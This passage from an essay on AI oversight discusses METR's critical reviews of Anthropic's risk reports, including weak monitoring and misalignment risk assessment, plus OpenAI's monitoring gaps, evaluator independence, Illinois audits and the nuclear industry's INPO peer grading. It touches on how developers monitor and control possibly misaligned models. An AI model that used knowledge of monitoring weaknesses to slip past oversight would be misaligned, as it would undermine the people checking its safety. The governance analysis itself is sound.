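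In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

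The October review followed the same pattern on a more serious subject, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

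An executive who hears only that METR agrees the risk is low misses the important part, which is why the risk is low. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, a more capable successor may not be safe.

Anthropic had already raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" in August. It does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the October review. The closest thing to a reply is the access it announced five days before the review, which lets METR examine the weak points directly. Anthropic's revisions earlier in the year show that somebody there reads METR's criticism closely, but not whether that person is an executive or whether anything besides the report changed.

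METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found gaps. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

Companies seem to redact more when they give evaluators deeper access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the report. By November METR was working inside Anthropic, studying how much AI had sped up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial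 one.

Still, readers learned something they would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

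Redacting a report weakens the pressure that publication puts on leaders, but the findings can still reach them because they are entitled to read the full version. An evaluator who had to choose might do better to let a few pages be redacted in return for an hour with the directors.

### Are there enough independent evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of those employees in a research centre. An accountant with such close ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

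METR's reviews have been critical, so the ties don't seem to have silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR's main protection is that Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a harsh report.

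The shortage of evaluators makes this worse. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is also due to assess OpenAI, so if its methods miss something, they may miss it at both companies. Few people know how to test the newest models, and many of those who do work for the developers, so a developer cannot easily replace an evaluator it has fallen out with.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois will be the first state to require outside scrutiny of AI developers. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer that dislikes the results won't be able to end the audits, though it could still look for a more lenient auditor.

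A yearly outside audit, like an internal one, will come too late for most decisions about particular models, but it could check whether executives responded to the findings they received.

Whether the audits reduce neglect will depend on who has to receive them. If an audit goes only to state officials and the developer's compliance staff, the directors could remain as uninformed as Blue Bell's directors were about listeria. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have sent its audits to the attorney general and a redacted version to the public. By contrast, American law requires the auditors of a listed company's accounts to report to a committee of its board, so executives can't keep a bad result from the directors by leaving it out of a briefing. Auditors of safety evaluations could also report to a board committee and present their results in person, which would take only a meeting.

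### Grading chief executives in front of their peers

The American nuclear industry went further and embarrassed chief executives whose plants did badly. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people borrowed from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant. They watch how people work, grade the plant and explain the results to the company's chief executive.

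Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO's president, Zack Pate, then gathered the chief executives once a year and showed them the grades of every plant by name. Strategic ignorance was now of little use to a chief executive who had ignored a report, because he had to sit among the people whose opinion he cared about most while they read his grade.

Grades also affected what plants paid for insurance. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. Some of the decline came from operators gaining experience and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightening its own rules over the same period. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO and government inspectors had missed.

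Peer pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its findings reached the leaders of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but they did little until the government closed the plant. The commission ordered the shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's top management in a scathing report, and early in 1988 the president resigned and the chief executive retired ahead of schedule.

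AI developers lack most of the conditions that helped INPO. No American regulator has comparable power to shut down a developer's operations, and no insurer sets premiums by an evaluator's grades. Nuclear companies mostly served separate regions, so they could lend one another inspectors and share embarrassing details without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a competitor's secrets, worth billions. INPO's inspectors also had a fairly clear idea of what a well-run plant looked like, while AI evaluators still disagree about what many test results mean.

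Rees's title refers to another condition, that one company's accident can harm all the others, and AI developers may be starting to share it. The nuclear companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end the industry, and federal law made them all help pay if the damage exceeded the plant's own insurance. After the break-in at Hugging Face, politicians and the public became more worried about every developer. But a developer can still hope to gain customers from a rival's accident, which a nuclear company in another state could not.

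Developers could copy the annual meeting without sharing their secrets if evaluators graded how leaders handled findings rather than the models themselves. Suppose METR picked 50 serious findings at each of four companies and counted how many had received a dated answer from an executive within two weeks. One company might have answered 46 and another 19. The chief executives could compare those numbers without learning how their rivals train models, and the one with 19 would have a year to improve before the next meeting. The evaluators would also have to read the answers, because a company could answer all 50 findings with "noted, proceed".
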